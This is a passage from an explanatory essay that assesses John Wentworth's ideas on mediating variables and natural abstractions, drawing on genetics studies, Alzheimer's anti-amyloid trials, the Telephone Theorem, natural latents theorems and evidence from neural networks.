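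They proposed an "omnigenic" model to explain this. A modest number of "core" genes affect the trait directly. The other genes active in the relevant cells are "peripheral" and affect the trait by changing how the core genes work. Any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene in the cell's regulatory network, so nearly every active gene has some effect. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the inherited variation.

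This almost exactly matches Wentworth's picture of the cell, in which a huge number of influences pass through a smaller set of mediators. But in 2017 it was a hypothesis that fitted the data, and "modest" doesn't specify how many core genes there are. Boyle and colleagues also expected a gradual transition from core to peripheral genes. If they are right, any list of core genes has to stop at an arbitrary point.

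Researchers can now test the network directly by turning down one gene at a time and measuring the activity of the others. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (2026) reports such an experiment on about two million human immune cells, with enough data to analyse the effects of turning down 7,300 genes. The researchers detected 96,762 changes among 8,001 other genes whose activity varied, or about 13 for each gene turned down. That is fewer than 0.2% of all possible pairs.

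These changes include indirect effects, so the result is evidence against the idea that any intervention measurably alters most of the cell. It doesn't rule out many effects too small to detect, because the researchers typically had only about 400 cells for each gene. The average may also hide large differences between genes. The review *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) describes networks in which a few "hub" genes have many connections and most genes have few.

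Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, went further and tried to connect the network to a human trait, the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. They took data on the effects of turning down each of 9,498 genes in a leukaemia cell line related to red blood cells. They sorted genes that are active together into 60 groups, or "programs". They then compared these data with the effects of broken genes in more than 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

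The final model for this trait contained five programs and three sets of genes that regulate programs. Its main pathways were haemoglobin production, the cell division cycle, and autophagy, in which a cell breaks down its own parts. For 43 of 59 important genes (73%), the model was right about whether losing the gene raises or lowers haemoglobin, which was much better than chance. One gene, *SUPT5H*, has an especially large effect. In the model, this is because it acts on all three pathways, and all three push haemoglobin in the same direction.

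So a small graph can make sense of many genes. But getting the direction right for 73% of the strongest ones falls far short of predicting a person's haemoglobin level, and it doesn't show that the pathways screen off the rest of the genome. The cell line was also little help with other blood cells, such as lymphocytes.

The autophagy result is a warning for anyone looking for mediators. Genes that regulate the autophagy program affected haemoglobin, but the genes inside the program had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues concluded that the activity of the genes inside the program is a "proxy" for the process and is not on the causal path, much like the speedometer on the sled.

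*Quantitative omnigenic model discovers interpretable genome-wide associations* describes a model of yeast that predicts gene activity about as well as the traditional approach with hundreds of times fewer parameters, because it uses what biologists already know about the network. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) found that a third of the interventions it examined affected likely core genes differently from peripheral ones, which supports the distinction. Its simulations also suggest that core genes often interact, so the effect of changing two of them is not the sum of their separate effects. In that case, researchers would still have many combinations to test even if there were few core genes.

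### Amyloid and the failed drugs

Most new drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and one commenter took this as evidence against short lists of mediating variables. The commenter argued that a company finds a variable that seems to mediate a disease and makes a drug that changes it, but patients don't get better because too many other variables matter. Wentworth replied that companies usually pick a variable that is correlated with the disease but often doesn't cause it and rarely mediates it.

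Wentworth gave the example of Alzheimer's disease. Pathologists noticed long ago that the brains of old people with dementia usually contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. Companies then spent years developing drugs to target the plaques. Citing Wikipedia, Wentworth wrote that one of the 244 Alzheimer's drugs in trials between 2002 and 2012 succeeded, and that most of the 244 were aimed at amyloid. As far as he could tell, nobody had found compelling evidence that plaques cause age-related memory problems. He thought that someone who understood mediation and knew the literature could have predicted the failures back in 2000.

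That goes a little far. Rare inherited mutations that alter amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age, which is a serious reason to think amyloid plays some part. But a variable can help start a disease without mediating its later course, and trials have since tested fairly directly whether amyloid mediates it.

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear plaques from the brain. If plaques mediated the decline, clearing them should largely stop it. In the main lecanemab trial, patients on the drug worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of dementia severity, compared with 1.66 points for patients on placebo. In the main donanemab trial, the figures after 76 weeks were 1.72 and 2.42. The drugs slowed the decline by 27% and 29%, so most of it continued even though they cleared plaques.

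Cochrane's April 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It found a trivial effect on memory and dementia severity at 18 months. In the trials that reported brain swelling, 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs developed it, compared with 12 on placebo. The review concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to be associated with clinically meaningful benefit, and that researchers should look at other mechanisms.

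Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that the pooled result is a poor guide to the two antibodies that seem to work best, because 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The objection matters to patients considering those two antibodies. It does less to support the claim that plaques are the mediator, because even the better drugs did not prevent most of the decline.

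Treatment may come too late if amyloid sets off damage that then continues without it. According to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026), a trial is exploring whether detecting the disease before symptoms appear can delay its progress. Another candidate is tau, the other main protein linked to the disease. Volpe's *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026) reports interim results from a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which targets tau. At 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale.

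Wentworth was probably right that the plaques were a bad choice of mediator, and his reply answers the commenter, since the failure of drugs aimed at the wrong variable is little evidence about how many variables matter. But he could give the same reply after every failure, so no number of failed drugs could count against claim 2. Support for the claim would have to come from a success, which Alzheimer's researchers don't yet have. An example would be a handful of measurements that predict how fast a particular patient will decline so well that further measurements add little.

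## From mediators to natural abstractions

The sled scientists started with one outcome and looked for the variables through which everything else affects it. For the other half of claim 4, Wentworth reverses the question: he starts with one system, such as a star or a box of gas, and looks for a summary through which it affects everything far away.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would include a position and a velocity for each. Pressure, volume and temperature are mostly enough to predict how hard the air pushes on a piston or how fast it will warm a cold spoon. *Science in a High-Dimensional World* uses the example of stars, whose gravitational pull can be summarized by their total mass. This summary is exact only for a perfectly round star, but a bulge matters less with distance. At the distance of the nearest star, even a large bulge on the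 Sun would change its pull by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

A short list of features for each outcome doesn't guarantee a short summary of the whole system. Suppose a thousand distant outcomes each depend on a dozen features of some machine. If no two outcomes share a feature, a summary that works for all of them has to include 12,000 features. Claim 2 could therefore be true even if most systems had no short summary.

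### The hypothesis

Three months after the essay, Wentworth announced a research project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can represent the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
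- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

People care about things like trees, cars and other people, so an AI system needs some grasp of those concepts to do what people want. Wentworth hoped that AI systems would reliably learn roughly the same concepts as humans, and that researchers could specify those concepts precisely.

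Wentworth presented the sled as an example of the hypothesis at work, and he argues in a set of slides that something like the hypothesis must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. But the success of science mainly supports abstractability. Human scientists who all find the same dozen variables have the same kind of brain and often similar training, so their agreement is weak evidence about what other kinds of mind would find.

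### What survives a long chain

Wentworth tried to explain what such summaries consist of in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). He starts from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the message after n whispers Mₙ. Each player hears only the player before, so nobody can restore what someone earlier lost. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) therefore never grows as n increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off, and from then on each whisper loses almost no information about M₀.

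Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time. Because these small errors accumulate, the message carries about 0.92 bits of information about the original after one whisper, 0.56 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred.

Wentworth proves that information passes from one link to the next without any loss only if the two messages have some feature in common that always matches. In symbols, there are functions f and g such that

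f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and this shared value contains everything that either message reveals about M₀. In the party game it might be the length of the message, which players often preserve even when they garble the words.

The links can also be layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive moments. Collisions between the molecules amplify tiny uncertainties until nobody can recover the original positions and velocities. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change, so those remain useful for predicting the gas much later. They are equivalent to the temperature, density and pressure that physicists already use.

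The match between links only has to become exact in the limit. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two pieces of string to the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Every cut adds a random error, so no single string preserves the length. But the average length of the current strings changes less each round because more errors cancel out. After any number of rounds, this average estimates the original length about as well as one direct copy would.

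One commenter thought the mathematics was close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that something with a minimum can't keep shrinking forever, and had no idea how to find the conserved quantities in general. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, proved the theorem formally, but noted that it doesn't limit how many quantities are conserved. A system might conserve a million, in which case its summary would not be short. Wentworth had described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven", but in reply to their critique he agreed that he had been overexcited. He had relied on intuitions from physics, where conserved quantities tend to be few, and granted that this arguably isn't true in general.

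A theorem about the limit of infinite distance also doesn't cover most useful abstractions, which matter only at finite distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a gear, whose speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint in 2023 about a related theorem. After learning from Wentworth that this theorem needed infinitely many variables, he objected that it could not explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows.

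Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results. Wentworth conceded to Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were the right approach, and later admitted that they had turned out harder than he expected.

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell prove results that do apply to finite systems and allow for errors. A latent is a variable, such as the unknown bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain what someone observes. They consider two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions on a latent Λ.

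*Mediation* requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once someone knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The 2021 essay uses "mediator" slightly differently, for a variable that stands between an outcome and its causes. Here, a mediator accounts for everything that two observations have in common. The bad meal that Reichenbach's actors shared is a mediator in this sense.

*Redundancy* requires each part to determine Λ by itself:

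H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

For example, someone can usually tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its frame in a photograph. If the match is only approximate, the two entropies have to be small instead of zero.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of air contains so many molecules that their energies determine the temperature to within about one part in a hundred million, and any other cubic millimetre gives practically the same value. Once someone knows the temperature, the exact state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about the state of another some distance away.

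Neither condition is enough alone, because each has trivial solutions. X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. X₂ does too, for the same reason. In the gas, a complete list of the positions and velocities in one chunk therefore mediates between that chunk and another, but it doesn't summarize the chunk. A constant satisfies the redundancy condition, since it can be read off from anything.

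The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. To see why, suppose one person works out Λ′ from X₁ and another works it out from X₂. They always get the same answer. But for any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Independent answers can always agree only if they never vary, so Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

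A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every other mediator therefore determines it, making it the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant variable, making it the largest of those. If two people each find a natural latent for the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The 2021 essay has no such guarantee. Two teams of sled scientists could each find a set of variables that predicts the speed perfectly, yet one team's list might be needlessly detailed or hard to translate into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell show exactly when this can't happen. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between those two variables. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he chose, if and only if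 hers is natural. The "only if" holds because Bob might have chosen either of the trivial mediators, X₁ itself or X₂ itself, so each of these must determine Alice's latent.

### Carol's coin

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

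The bias is a perfect mediator because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The median is approximately redundant because both batches usually have the same median. Someone who has seen only the second batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. For these coins, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities, the median is close to a toss-up.

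With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + 2r

where m is the error in mediation and r the error in redundancy. Here m is zero and r is 0.058, so anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful version of the proof reduces the limit to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the general bound is correct but about three times too large.

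The median is not a natural latent because it leaves out too much. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, seeing 900 heads in the first batch will still lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The bias includes the missing information, but she can only estimate the bias from either batch.

### When there isn't one

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. In the exact case, some feature of X₁ must always match a feature of X₂, and the two variables must be independent given that feature. Suppose two yes-or-no variables are each "yes" half the time and agree 90% of the time. Only a constant feature always matches, and the variables are not independent given a constant. Allowing for errors hardly helps, because using a constant as the latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, while using one of the variables leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it for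 someone who sees only the other.

Even the gas has to be in equilibrium. If one end of the box is next to a heater, the chunks have different temperatures and no single reading describes them all.

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, which covers latents that nobody can determine exactly. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose someone who has seen the mirror would learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa. The temperature is then a *stochastic* natural latent, although neither observation gives its exact value. Whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog may be a *deterministic* natural latent, one that can be determined exactly, but only if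 goose pimples start at about the same temperature as the fog.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner guarantee for Alice and Bob. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error exists too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and that August they published their own. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in it that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair.

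The 2025 paper's theorems didn't depend on that proof. But according to the post that announced the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, the proof had seemed to justify using the deterministic definition without losing generality. Without the proof, some stochastic latents might have had no deterministic counterpart.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026 after about a month of work with AI models, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. For any two variables with finitely many values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. A factor this large makes the guarantee weak in practice. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1.771 bits, which could be more than all the information the two variables share. Others soon reduced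 the factor to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is around 2, and one commenter proved that it is at least 1.948.

### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that there had been no major tests almost two years after he announced the project, although on three occasions in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running some soon. Wentworth replied that he had run fairly simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He wrote that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and that the details he was still working out were the ones where it was hard to know what an experiment was measuring.

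Chan, Lang and Jenner considered the evidence about convergence from other researchers' work on neural networks to be mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits. But separately trained copies of the language model BERT generalised differently, and networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple mathematical task.

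Wentworth and Lorell were more confident in 2025. They pointed out that people can merge separate networks into one that works, and that modern networks seem largely to converge on common internal representations. This is good evidence that the networks resemble one another, but they also learn from much the same human photographs, text and code, so they could have picked up human concepts from the people who made the data. One test in Wentworth's original plan would avoid this problem by simulating a physical environment with known abstractions, training a network on it, and checking whether the network learns them.

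Even if two networks have the same information, one may be unable to use the other's version of it. Two large prime numbers and their product contain the same information, yet recovering the primes from the product can take an impractical amount of computation. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this point with a similar example from cryptography, and Wentworth agreed completely. The point also applies to the later uniqueness theorem, since natural latents that differ only in their labels could still be very hard to translate into one another.

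### Does the summary depend on the observer?

To apply these definitions, one first has to divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Physicists can describe such a pair by the position of each particle, in which case either position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. They also use the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy disappears.

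Wentworth replied that the locality of physics strongly favours dividing things into small regions of space and time. On this view, variables that mix the states of several distant regions don't make sense as parts. His critics were not convinced, since the centre of mass of many particles seems a reasonable variable even though it combines all their positions. Locality rules out most arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't determine how large the regions should be or which of their properties an observer can detect.

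*Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that abstractions depend on the observer. Wentworth's example of stars shows how they could. A star's mass summarises its gravitational pull, but an astronomer with a telescope and a prism can also learn what the star is made of, so for that astronomer the information relevant far away includes the star's chemistry. A creature that could detect only gravity would have no use for the concept of a hydrogen-rich star.

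The 2025 theorems don't resolve this objection, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up the observations and on what to predict about them. If they agree on both, their natural latents will match. The theorems give no reason to expect a match between observers with very different senses.

Wentworth accepts that an abstraction can depend on what else exists. He wrote in a comment that if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, much of its genetic sequence would predict nothing about things far away. While there are many similar trees, the DNA they share can be a natural abstraction. This dependence is compatible with convergence, since every observer of the same forest could still arrive at the same concept. But if the concept depends on the observer's senses, convergence can hold only among observers whose senses are similar enough.
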